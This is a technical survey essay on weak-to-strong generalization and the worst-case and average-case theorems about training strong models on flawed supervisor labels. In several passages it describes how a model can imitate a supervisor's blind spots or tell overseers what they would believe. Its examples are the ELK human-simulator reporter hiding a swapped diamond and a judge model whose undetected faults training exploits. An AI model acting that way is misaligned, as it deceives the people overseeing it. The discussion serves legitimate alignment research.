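# Whether worst-case impossibility results undermine weak-to-strong generalization as an alignment strategy

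## The strategy and the objection to it

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model to perform better than the weaker person or model whose labels it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They proposed using the effect to align future AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors, that is, to make them do what people intend.

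Developers today align language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more frequent. This works only as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant's answers about it are true. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) repeats the example almost unchanged and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

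Some work is also hard to judge even when it is short. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People have no crisp criterion for deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but they do it well. They are less reliable at deciding what an experiment implies about a model's honesty. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. Asking several reviewers helps against random mistakes, but not against systematic ones that all of them make.

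One response, called scalable oversight, is to improve the judgement itself, for instance by having AI systems criticise each other's work or by breaking a task into pieces that people can check. Weak-to-strong generalization instead trains a capable model on the flawed judgement and relies on how the model learns from it.

Hope for the strategy rests on pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and picks up a great deal of knowledge. Fine-tuning, a much shorter stage, then adapts the model to a particular task. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should already have some internal representation of whether the code follows the user's instructions. If so, the labels only have to elicit that knowledge, by indicating which of the distinctions the model already represents is the one its trainers want. Labels that are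 wrong a quarter of the time might be good enough for that. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives theoretical support for this argument. In the mathematical setting it analyses, noise prevents a strong model without pretraining from finding the right answer, while pretraining starts the model close enough to that answer for learning to overcome the supervisor's bias.

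*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes complementary knowledge to explain how a model with 60% accuracy can train on a teacher with only 70% accuracy and reach 75%. On this account, the teacher and student are wrong about different things, so the student can learn things it lacked from the teacher's labels while keeping some of what it already knew.

### Terms and measures

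A weak supervisor is a person or model that provides fallible labels for training. A weak label is any label from that supervisor, right or wrong, and the strong student is the more capable model trained on these labels. In experiments, the supervisor is usually a small language model standing in for a human, and the student is a larger one standing in for a superhuman system.

To measure how well the student has done, experimenters train a second copy of the strong model on correct labels and compare the two. The second copy's performance is called the strong ceiling, and it is usually below 100%. Burns and colleagues treat this ceiling as an approximation of everything the strong model knows about the task.

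Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the supervisor.

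PGR is a ratio, so it can be high even when the student is not very accurate. With a supervisor at 60%, a ceiling at 62% and a student at 61.8%, the PGR is 0.9, although this student answers far fewer questions correctly than the one with a PGR of 0.6. Both the ceiling and the test also require correct labels. Experimenters have these labels, but, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, nobody will have them for tasks that only a superhuman model can do.

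PGR also doesn't show where the student's mistakes come from. That requires the error replication rate, which is the share of the supervisor's errors on unseen items that the student repeats. Burns and colleagues report it as the agreement between student and supervisor on items where the supervisor is wrong. If the test in the first example has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor gets 400 wrong and the student 280. If all 280 are among the supervisor's 400, the error replication rate is 0.7. If the student repeats only 100 of the supervisor's errors and adds 180 of its own, the rate is 0.25. The PGR is 0.6 in both cases, even though the first student has inherited much of its supervisor's pattern of errors and the second has inherited little of it.

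### The truth or the supervisor's opinion

Suppose a reviewer labels 10,000 changes to a program as safe or unsafe. She never notices race conditions, which are bugs that arise when two parts of a program alter the same data at the same time, but she makes no other mistakes. If 300 of the changes contain a race condition and no other fault, she wrongly labels those 300 as safe, and her labels are 97% accurate.

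A model trained on these labels could learn to predict whether a change is safe, in which case it would disagree with her on 300 of the 10,000 training examples. It could instead match every label by learning to predict what she would say, including her errors, which is called supervisor imitation. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours imitation on these examples. Imitation may also be easier to learn here, because the model can match her perfectly by ignoring race conditions.

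On new code with the same mix of faults, the two models would give identical verdicts except on race conditions, which the model that had learned safety would flag and the imitator would pass every time. The imitator would have an error replication rate of 1 and a PGR of 0, but it would still be 97% accurate.

If the reviewer had instead missed 300 bugs of all sorts because she was tired, nothing in the code would indicate which ones she would miss. A student could memorise the individual mistakes but could not extend them to new code, and the best way to predict her labels would be to give the correct ones. But she consistently misses race conditions, and the student can predict that error from the input.

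*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, drew this distinction before the experiments were run. It uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera and train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening inside. A reporter called a direct translator answers from the system's own representation of the vault, while one called a human simulator answers with whatever a person watching the camera would believe. If someone swaps the diamond for a fake and the picture looks normal, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

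Christiano and colleagues point out that both reporters fit the training data perfectly as long as people label only scenes they fully understand and make no mistakes, so it is unclear which one training would produce. If people make any mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because, in their words, it "correctly copies the mistake".

### The objection and the reply

The objection is that weak labels alone cannot determine which of the two a student will learn. A departure from the labels is an improvement where the supervisor was wrong and a loss where the supervisor was right, and the labels look the same in both cases. Worst-case theorems make this precise by showing that no student is guaranteed to beat its supervisor in every case the assumptions allow, including the least favourable. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a recent version for students that learn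 by linear methods. It constructs two worlds with the same inputs and weak labels but different true answers. Training on those labels gives the student a mean squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Even unlimited unlabeled data cannot reveal which world one is in. Correct labels can, but superhuman tasks lack them. Critics add that ordinary training pushes the student toward imitating its supervisor. Burns and colleagues themselves expect that a student which simply fits the weak labels, given infinite data, would imitate its supervisor perfectly and score a PGR of zero. Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works even in the worst case, so for them one plausible world in which a strategy fails, however unlikely, is reason enough to look for a different strategy.

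Defenders of the strategy reply that the theorems cover students and supervisors that will not arise in practice. A real student is pretrained and then trains only briefly on the labels, so it favours some of the rules that fit them over others. It tends towards the most salient features, meaning those that it already represents and that training most readily picks out. Burns and colleagues assume that a concept such as honesty will be natural enough to a superhuman model for weak labels to elicit it. If the truth is such a concept and the supervisor's pattern of mistakes is not, the student should learn the truth even though imitating the supervisor would fit the labels better. Some worst-case results also rest on adversarial label noise, in which an opponent chooses which labels are wrong, up to a set limit. Defenders reply that human supervisors err through carelessness or ignorance and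 do not place their mistakes to mislead a particular student as badly as possible. They therefore favour an average-case claim, one that holds on average or with high probability over a stated distribution of cases. They can also point to OpenAI's 2023 experiments, in which students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting.

### Three claims for the strategy

How much the objection matters depends on what one wants from the strategy, and its advocates could be making any of three claims.

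The most modest claim for weak-to-strong generalization is that students usually improve on their supervisors. Because this claim is about frequency, a theorem showing that a student can fail to improve does not refute it. Refuting it would require showing that failures are common among the models and tasks people actually use.

A stronger claim is that students improve enough to be useful, which depends on the size of the gain and on the alternatives. When Burns and colleagues trained students to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap, which is an improvement but hardly one to build on. Gains can also fail to carry over to other settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods on a pair of small models. Two human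 researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97. But one of the agents' best ideas yielded a gain of only half a percentage point on a production model, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model and do not regard the result as a fundamental limit.

The most demanding claim is that people can rely on such students where an error would be catastrophic. High average accuracy does not establish this. The imitator of the code reviewer is right 97% of the time but wrong about every race condition, so its safety depends on how much harm a race condition can do. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes the danger as a strong model becoming confidently wrong in its supervisor's blind spots. The danger can grow if developers use the student as a judge and train a second model to get high ratings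 from it, because training will favour whatever faults the judge fails to detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, warned that models that learn to earn high human ratings may produce errors that human evaluators cannot detect.

Burns and colleagues want to understand when and why the methods work, because they do not think benchmark scores can justify trusting them in high-stakes use. The most demanding use they describe would require an elicited capability robust enough to serve as the reward for training other systems, while the least demanding would only have people question it by hand. Their own plan, which falls between these, is to align the first model capable of automating alignment research and have it do the research on aligning its successors. They assume this first model will be only moderately superhuman.

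Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this lowers the standard by much. Alignment research itself includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and if nobody can evaluate performance on a task, nobody can directly measure how well a model has generalized to it. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but in alignment research they may be discovered only after developers, reassured by the research, have deployed a misaligned system.

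## What the worst-case theorems prove

If trainers know only a limit on how often the supervisor is wrong, no student, however capable, has a better worst-case guarantee than one that copies the supervisor's answers. This is the simplest worst-case theorem about weak supervision, and it takes a few lines to prove.

### The basic lower bound

The inputs are a large set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given change to a program is safe. The supervisor's answers are g, the true answers are f and the student's answers are h. The supervisor is wrong on at most a share ε of the inputs, where ε is at most 1/2, and f can be any set of answers consistent with that bound. No single input makes up a noticeable share of the total, so we can always choose a set of inputs of exactly the size needed. The student may see the supervisor's answer to every input, so the results don't depend on a shortage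 of labels.

Let d be the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the supervisor. The proof uses two cases to show that some permitted truth is bad for this particular student.

Suppose first that d, the share of inputs on which the student h and the supervisor g disagree, is at most 1 − ε. Let the supervisor be right on all of these inputs, so that the student is wrong on them. The two agree on the remaining share, 1 − d. Since this is at least ε, we can choose a set of size ε within it and let both be wrong there. This truth is permitted because the supervisor is wrong only on that set. The student is wrong on both sets, a total share of d + ε.

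Now suppose that d is greater than 1 − ε, and consider the case where the supervisor is always right. The student's error rate is then d, which is greater than ε because ε is at most 1/2.

So every student errs on at least ε of the inputs under some permitted truth. A student that copies g errs only where g does, on at most ε of the inputs. Copying therefore has the best guarantee available, and in the first case, disagreeing with the supervisor on some fraction of the inputs raises the worst-case error by that fraction.

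The code reviewer who never notices race conditions mislabels at most 3% of changes, and the student disagrees with her on the 3% that contain a race condition. If those are her mistakes, the student makes none. But her labels would be the same if race conditions were harmless and she were wrong about some other 3% of changes, and then the student would be wrong on 6%. Anyone who knows what a race condition is will find the second case absurd, but the theorem allows it because its only assumption is that she is wrong on at most 3% of changes.

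Answering at random doesn't help either. Suppose the student departs from g with probability p on every input, and the supervisor is wrong on exactly ε. The student's expected error is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + p(1 − 2ε),

which is never below ε as long as ε is at most 1/2. If p varies from input to input, imagine placing the supervisor's errors uniformly at random. The student's average error over all placements follows the same formula, with the average of p in place of p, so at least one placement is that bad.

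This last step also shows that the bound doesn't need an opponent. If the truth were drawn at random from all the answer sheets that differ from g on a share ε, no student would do better than the supervisor on average. The bound comes from treating all those answer sheets as possible. As long as they all remain possible, a larger model or a longer training run changes nothing, because the proof covers every h, however the student arrived at it.

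The theorem shows only that for each student there is a possible set of true answers on which it fails, and this set may differ from student to student. No single set makes every student fail, because some student happens to give exactly those answers.

### What breaks the bound

A student can do better with more information about what the truth could be. Suppose the truth belongs to a known class of candidates, any two of which differ on more than 2ε of the inputs. Then at most one candidate lies within ε of the supervisor's answers. Two candidates that close to the supervisor's answers could differ from each other on at most 2ε of the inputs, because wherever they differ, at least one of them must differ from the supervisor. The truth is itself within ε of the supervisor's answers, so the student can recover it by finding the one candidate that is.

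Engineers use the same reasoning to send messages over noisy lines. If the permitted messages differ enough from one another, the receiver can recover the right one from a corrupted copy.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on up to 20% of code changes, and the labels could stand for one of three properties: the change is safe, it follows the style guide, or it is short. Any two of these properties differ on at least 45% of changes. If the labels differ from safety on 18% of changes, they must differ from each of the other properties on at least 27%, which is over the limit. Only safety fits, so the student learns to classify every change correctly from labels that are 82% accurate. This is a simple case of what Burns and colleagues hope elicitation can do. The result holds even if an opponent chooses which 18% of the labels are wrong, so it is also a worst-case guarantee, but a favourable one.

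Candidate concepts must differ on strictly more than 2ε of inputs, where ε is the supervisor's error rate. If two candidates differ on exactly 2ε, the supervisor's labels can disagree with each of them on ε, so the labels don't show which is true. A student that picks one of the two is then either perfect or wrong on 2ε, twice the supervisor's error rate. When several natural concepts lie close together, a student that always picks one near the labels can therefore do worse than a student that copies the labels.

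A more serious difficulty is that the class of candidates cannot contain both the truth and the labels g of a supervisor who makes mistakes. The separation condition requires any two members of the class to differ on more than a 2ε fraction of the inputs, but the truth and g differ on at most ε. Both can therefore belong to the class only if they are identical, which would mean the supervisor made no mistakes. The escape therefore depends on ruling out in advance that the supervisor's labels are all correct.

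For the code reviewer, the two candidates are "safe" and "what this reviewer would call safe". They differ on 3% of changes, and her labels fit the second perfectly. Christiano and colleagues built their human simulator around a candidate like the second. A model pretrained on human writing has presumably learned a lot about what people believe as well as what is true, so it is hard to assume that it has no concept of the supervisor's opinion.

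Allowing g as a candidate again doesn't restore the whole bound, though. If the only two candidates are "safe" and "what the supervisor would call safe," a student can flag half of the race conditions and be wrong on 1.5% of changes whichever candidate is correct. Copying the supervisor risks being wrong on 3%. But if the supervisor is right about everything, the student's 1.5% are errors she didn't make, so it still has no guarantee of beating her.

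### Classical limits with adversarial errors

Learning theorists studied corrupted training data long before anyone proposed weak-to-strong generalization. They mostly used Leslie Valiant's model, in which a learner sees random examples labelled by an unknown rule from a known class and must, with high probability, find a rule close to it. In the malicious-noise version, an opponent may replace each example with probability η. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learner can then guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced a harsher version in *PAC learning with nasty noise* (2002). There the opponent sees the whole sample before choosing which fraction η of it to corrupt, and the limit rises to 2η.

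Both proofs construct cases in which two different truths produce the same data. Kearns and Li choose two rules and pair each with an adversary that corrupts the examples to cancel out the difference between the rules. The learner sees identical examples either way and can only guess which rule is true. This limit holds however many examples the learner gets. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that, close to the limit, halving the remaining distance roughly quadruples the minimum number of examples.

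In the proof for nasty noise, as Blanc (2026) recounts it in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, two candidate rules differ only in their answer to one repeated question, which makes up a fraction 2η of the data. The opponent corrupts half of that question's labels, so the learner sees "yes" and "no" equally often whichever rule is true. If the learner has to commit to one answer, it is wrong on 2η of the data under one of the rules.

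Blanc shows how much of this depends on requiring the learner to give a definite answer. A learner that may answer with probabilities, as a weather forecaster does, can have a better guarantee in every version. With η at 10%, the best guaranteed errors are as follows, ignoring a margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

| What the opponent can do | One fixed answer per question | Random answers allowed |
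|---|---|---|
| Replace a random 10% of examples with anything (malicious noise) | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Choose 10% of the examples and replace them with anything (nasty noise) | 20% | 15%, or 10% if the learner knows how inputs are distributed |
| Choose 10% of the labels and flip them | 20% | 10% |

The last row is closest to weak supervision, where the inputs are genuine and only the labels are suspect. The best guaranteed error rate there is 10%, the same as the supervisor's. Fixed answers do worse than random ones only because some questions recur often enough to noticeably affect the error rate. Blanc shows that without such questions, a learner can convert random answers into fixed ones with almost no added error, so the figure falls to 10% for both, which matches the basic bound.

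The first row is more encouraging. An opponent who can write anything into a random 10% of the examples still cannot push the best learner's error above 5.6%, because chance decides which correct examples disappear. Kearns and Li point to a still larger contrast between malicious errors and random mislabelling. For some classes of logical formulas, efficient learners can tolerate any rate of random mislabelling below one half, whereas a malicious opponent defeats every learner at an error rate slightly below the learner's target error. So the limit depends heavily on how much control the opponent has, as well as on the share of bad labels.

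### Whether simplicity can rule out the supervisor's opinion

In all these theorems, the learner is given the class of candidate rules. A pretrained model has no such list, so something else has to make it favour "safe" over "what the supervisor would call safe". A natural suggestion is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. If the truth is simple and the supervisor's pattern of mistakes is complicated, a student biased towards simple rules might reject the rule that reproduces the supervisor's judgments.

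Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails in a closely related problem, inferring what a person wants from what she does. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, called the policy, and has to recover both parts. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so, as in the basic bound, more observation doesn't help.

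"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof is that for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy, so pairing this planner with any reward function produces the same behaviour.

The reviewer's record of approvals therefore fits several accounts of what she wants and how well she pursues it. She may want safe code and overlook race conditions. She may want exactly the code she approves and never make a mistake. Or she may want unsafe code but be so bad at getting it that she keeps approving safe code instead. A system built to give her what she wants would act differently under each account.

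Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm of guessing wrong by regret, the value a person loses when a system acts on the wrong reward function instead of the right one. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they show that, whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with the evidence gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

Impossibility results of this kind usually disappear once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask which pairs of planner and reward function are simplest, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy and takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, which puts them among the simplest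 available. One combines a planner that always outputs the policy with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward with a reward function that rewards the person for whatever she does.

In weak-to-strong generalization, the planner-reward pair that rewards a person for whatever she does corresponds to treating every one of the supervisor's labels as correct by definition. Because this explanation is among the simplest, a preference for simplicity can't be relied on to exclude it.

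Another pair reverses both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of the reward it is given. The two reversals cancel, and the behaviour is unchanged. Writing down this pair takes at most a few extra symbols, so simplicity barely separates a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

To complete their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann need the reasonable pair, which people would recognise as a fair account of someone's goals and biases, to be clearly more complex than the degenerate pairs. They conjecture that it is and argue for this informally. A reasonable account must include a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements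 about what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The reasonable pair is complex, but that doesn't show it is more complex than the degenerate pairs. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, and a program has to generate that policy somehow. Perhaps the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour is to represent her real goals and biases and let them interact. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would first have to reproduce it. The three informal arguments are compatible with this possibility.

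One can also object that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could always propose an empty starting state together with a "law" that lists everything that happens. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison is limited, however, because a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any account that predicts them correctly, while someone who wants to act on a person's preferences has to choose between accounts that predict the same behaviour but imply opposite actions.

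Armstrong and Mindermann think there is a way around their theorem. It applies to people as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. They must therefore share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would let a system infer the rest from data. One plausible assumption is that people who say "I should have caught that" often mean it.

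Pretraining on human writing exposes a model to many such judgements, and it may have learned the assumptions behind them. It also gives the model evidence about code that doesn't come from the reviewer, such as programmers' discussions of the effects of race conditions. The result therefore applies most strongly to labels about values, where people's behaviour is nearly the only evidence. For factual labels, it doesn't settle whether training makes the student use what it learned about the facts or about the reviewer.

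### Lower bounds for weak-to-strong learning itself

Recent theorems apply the same kind of reasoning to students that train by specified methods. The simplest one limits how far a student's performance can differ from its supervisor's. In the yes-or-no setting, if the two disagree on a share d of the inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most d. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar limit in a more general setting, where the gain or loss is at most on the order of the square root of the disagreement. Developers can measure disagreement without correct labels, so they can always bound the size of the change, but they can't tell from disagreement alone whether the student has improved or got worse.

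Li and Cai show that weak labels alone can't be used to separate the truth from the supervisor's errors, because adding any pattern to the truth and subtracting it from the errors leaves every label unchanged. Their two worlds share the same labels, built from three independent coin flips u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The truth is u/2 + v in one world and the negative of that in the other. In the first world, the supervisor's v term is correct, and dropping it raises the mean squared error from the supervisor's 3.25 to the student's 4.25. In the second world, the v term has the wrong sign, and dropping it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25.

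For a single supervisor, the only unknown in the student's gain is the correlation between the truth and the part of the supervisor's labels that the student discards. A modest sample of correct labels can estimate this correlation, though more are needed when the gain is close to zero. Li and Cai also consider how to weight several supervisors, where the number of unknowns is at most one less than the number of supervisors, however large the student's internal representation is. Their results cover squared error and linear learners, so they don't apply to ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

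Some bounds apply only to particular methods. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) treat a pretrained model as a mixture of ways of answering, which they call latent concepts, and alignment as changing how often the model uses each one. They show that training directly on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes, because the weak labels and the model's original behaviour are both biased, and mixing them doesn't generally cancel the biases. In label refinement, the strong model is given some weakly labelled examples and writes better labels. This also leaves an error, because flawed examples rarely rule out every wrong concept completely.

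Yet Somerstep and colleagues also construct a procedure that recovers the right answers in their setting, given enough data. It relies on the strong assumption that the pretrained model already contains the right way of answering under each concept and only the proportions are unknown. Like the separation argument, it succeeds by narrowing the list of candidates for the truth. They describe the procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

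A lower bound on the student's error can also leave plenty of room for improvement. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks in which only the last layer learns. The supervisor is a narrow network that has learned from correct labels as well as its size allows. The student is infinitely wide and learns from the supervisor's outputs. Using an approximation that closely matches their simulations, they show that the student's error cannot be lower than the square of the supervisor's. On a scale where predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best.

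The truth can be written as a sum of components, some simple and some complex, whose sizes add up to 1. On average over its random neurons, the supervisor misses a fraction a of each component, which is close to 0 for simple components and close to 1 for those beyond its capacity. Its total error is the average of a, weighted by the size of the components. Part of that error is random noise from its neurons, which the student can filter out. The rest is signal that the supervisor never captured, and the student can't recover it from the supervisor's outputs. This part equals the weighted average of a². Because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's.

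In some cases the student reaches this limit if training stops at the right time. If training never stops, the student ends up with exactly the supervisor's error. The right time depends on how complex the truth is, so the trainer has to know or estimate that complexity. Oliveira and Paquette find examples in which the truth mixes components of different complexity, no single stopping time suits them all, and the student falls short of the quadratic gain.

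## What the average-case theorems prove

Theorems in favour of weak-to-strong generalization avoid the lower bounds because their assumptions rule out most of the ground truths that those bounds allow. Each theorem makes assumptions about the supervisor's mistakes and how the student learns, then proves that the student outperforms its supervisor. Only some are average-case claims in the strict sense, holding with high probability over random data or random networks. Others hold in every case that meets their assumptions.

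### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a crude rule for labelling film reviews as the supervisor. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule is deterministic, so it mislabels the same reviews every time. A capable student can still improve on the rule by correctly classifying reviews that the rule mislabels, which the paper calls pseudolabel correction, and by classifying reviews that the rule leaves unlabelled, called coverage expansion.

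Pseudolabel correction depends on mislabelled inputs having neighbours with correct labels. For example, the supervisor mislabels a positive review that calls a film's monsters horrible, but correctly labels a paraphrase that calls them incredible. A student that gives both versions the same answer can't match both labels. If it copies the supervisor's mistake, training penalises it for disagreeing with the correct labels nearby.

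The theorem treats each true answer separately. Among the inputs with a given true answer, the supervisor mislabels a share ε, which must be less than half. Each input has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases. The inputs satisfy expansion with constant c if every large enough group U of correctly labelled inputs has

P(neighbours of U | wrongly labelled) > c × P(U | correctly labelled).

With c = 0.8, for example, a group containing half of the correctly labelled inputs must neighbour more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. This requirement applies only to groups on which some possible student is consistently right.

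Take a student that always gives neighbours the same answer and is right on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled inputs. By expansion, it must also be right on at least 3c/4 of the supervisor's mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, each disagreement with the supervisor is either a correction or a new error. If the student disagrees on a share d of the inputs, it follows that

student's error ≤ d + ε(1 − 3c/2).

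Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs, c is 0.8 and the student disagrees with the supervisor on 15%. The student then corrects at least 60% of the mistakes, which is 12% of all inputs. That leaves at most 3% of inputs where it introduces a new error and at most 8% where it copies the supervisor's mistake, so its error is at most 11%. In the full theorem, an upper limit on d ensures that the student is right on enough of the correctly labelled inputs, and an extra term covers inputs where the student treats neighbours inconsistently. A more general version only requires the student to give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours.

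Coverage expansion requires the unlabelled inputs to have neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled inputs. In the simplest case, the neighbours of any group of unlabelled inputs make up at least as large a share of each kind of labelled input as the group does of the unlabelled inputs. A consistent student that is wrong on a share e of the unlabelled inputs is then wrong on at least a share e of each kind of labelled input. If those shares are exactly e, the student disagrees with the labels on a share ε + e(1 − 2ε) of the labelled inputs. For example, if 20% of the labels are wrong (ε = 0.2) and the student disagrees with 26% of all the labels, it is wrong on 10% of the unlabelled inputs, even though the supervisor labelled none of them.

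Lang and colleagues tested the theory on the film-review rule, using a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text representation as the student. Among negative reviews, the rule mislabelled 11%, the measured expansion was 0.85, and a tighter version of the bound put the student's error at no more than 5%. The actual error was 4% in the worst of five training runs. Among positive reviews, the rule mislabelled 33% and the expansion was only 0.50. The bound was 37%, higher than the rule's own error, so it did not guarantee any improvement, and the student's error was 35%. The theory predicted which mistakes the student would correct, though only in one small experiment. Measuring expansion required correct labels, because one has to know which examples are mislabelled to check whether they have correctly labelled neighbours. Even with those labels, they could only estimate the expansion,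 by sampling students rather than checking every possible one.

The code reviewer who never notices race conditions shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose neighbours are programs that differ in wording but contain the same fault. If she wrongly approves a change, she also wrongly approves all its neighbours. Her mistakes therefore have no correctly labelled neighbours, so c is zero. The bound becomes d + ε, which is the worst case that counting alone already allows.

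She may still give the student some useful evidence. She correctly rejects the changes that contain both a race condition and a fault she notices, and the student could learn from these to associate race conditions with rejection. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on Lang and colleagues' theorem and traces expansion to such overlap points, which contain both a pattern the supervisor recognises and one it doesn't. But she also approves every change whose only fault is a race condition, which teaches the student that race conditions are acceptable.

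### Mistakes that the student cannot express

Another group of theorems doesn't need neighbours. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider numerical predictions and measure error by the mean squared difference from the truth. The student picks the function closest to the supervisor's labels from a class of functions available to it. They assume that this class contains the truth and is convex, which means that it also contains every weighted average of any two functions in it. If fine-tuning adjusts only the last linear layer of a network, as is common, the class is convex. Then

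student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement,

where the disagreement, which they call misfit, is the mean squared difference between student and supervisor. A supervisor with an error of 0.20 and a disagreement of 0.07 guarantee a student error of at most 0.13. Because the class contains the truth, the strong ceiling has an error of zero, so the student recovers at least 0.07/0.20, or 35%, of the gap.

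The proof is geometric. Call the truth f, the supervisor's function g and the student's function h. Write ‖a − b‖² for the mean squared difference between two functions and ⟨a, b⟩ for the mean of their product. By convexity, the class contains every function h + t(f − h) on the straight line from the student to the truth. None of them is closer to the supervisor than h is, so for every t between 0 and 1

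‖g − h − t(f − h)‖² ≥ ‖g − h‖².

Expanding the left side and dividing by t gives 2⟨g − h, f − h⟩ ≤ t‖f − h‖². Since t can be as small as we like, ⟨g − h, f − h⟩ can't be positive, so the triangle formed by the three functions has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. The squared length of the side opposite that angle, ‖g − f‖², is therefore at least ‖g − h‖² + ‖h − f‖², which is the bound. If the class consists of all linear combinations of a set of features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the disagreement. The gain and the disagreement also matched closely in experiments by Charikar and colleagues.

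The bound holds for any supervisor errors, even ones an adversary chose. But the student gains only by failing to reproduce the supervisor's labels. If the student's function class contains both the true function and the supervisor's, the function that best fits the labels is the supervisor's own, so the disagreement and the guaranteed gain are both zero. The student therefore has to be able to express the true function but not the supervisor's mistakes. This is an awkward requirement for a superhuman model, which could probably predict its supervisor's opinions quite well.

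The bound also requires the true function to be in the student's function class. It isn't in Li and Cai's two worlds, where the disagreement is 1. The bound would imply that the error falls by at least 1, but in one of the worlds it rises by 1. Charikar and colleagues allow the true function to lie slightly outside the class by adding a term on the order of √δ, where δ is the smallest error that any function in the class can achieve. This term can be large even when δ is small. If δ is 0.01 and we ignore the constant, the term is 0.1, which is more than the gain of 0.07 in the example. Learning from a finite sample of weak labels adds further terms, which shrink slowly as the sample grows.

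Developers can measure the disagreement without correct labels, so they can use the theorem to measure improvement on superhuman tasks, but only if they know that the truth lies in or very near the student's class. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing, from several supervisors, the one with the smallest difference between its error and its disagreement with the student, but calculating that error requires correct labels.

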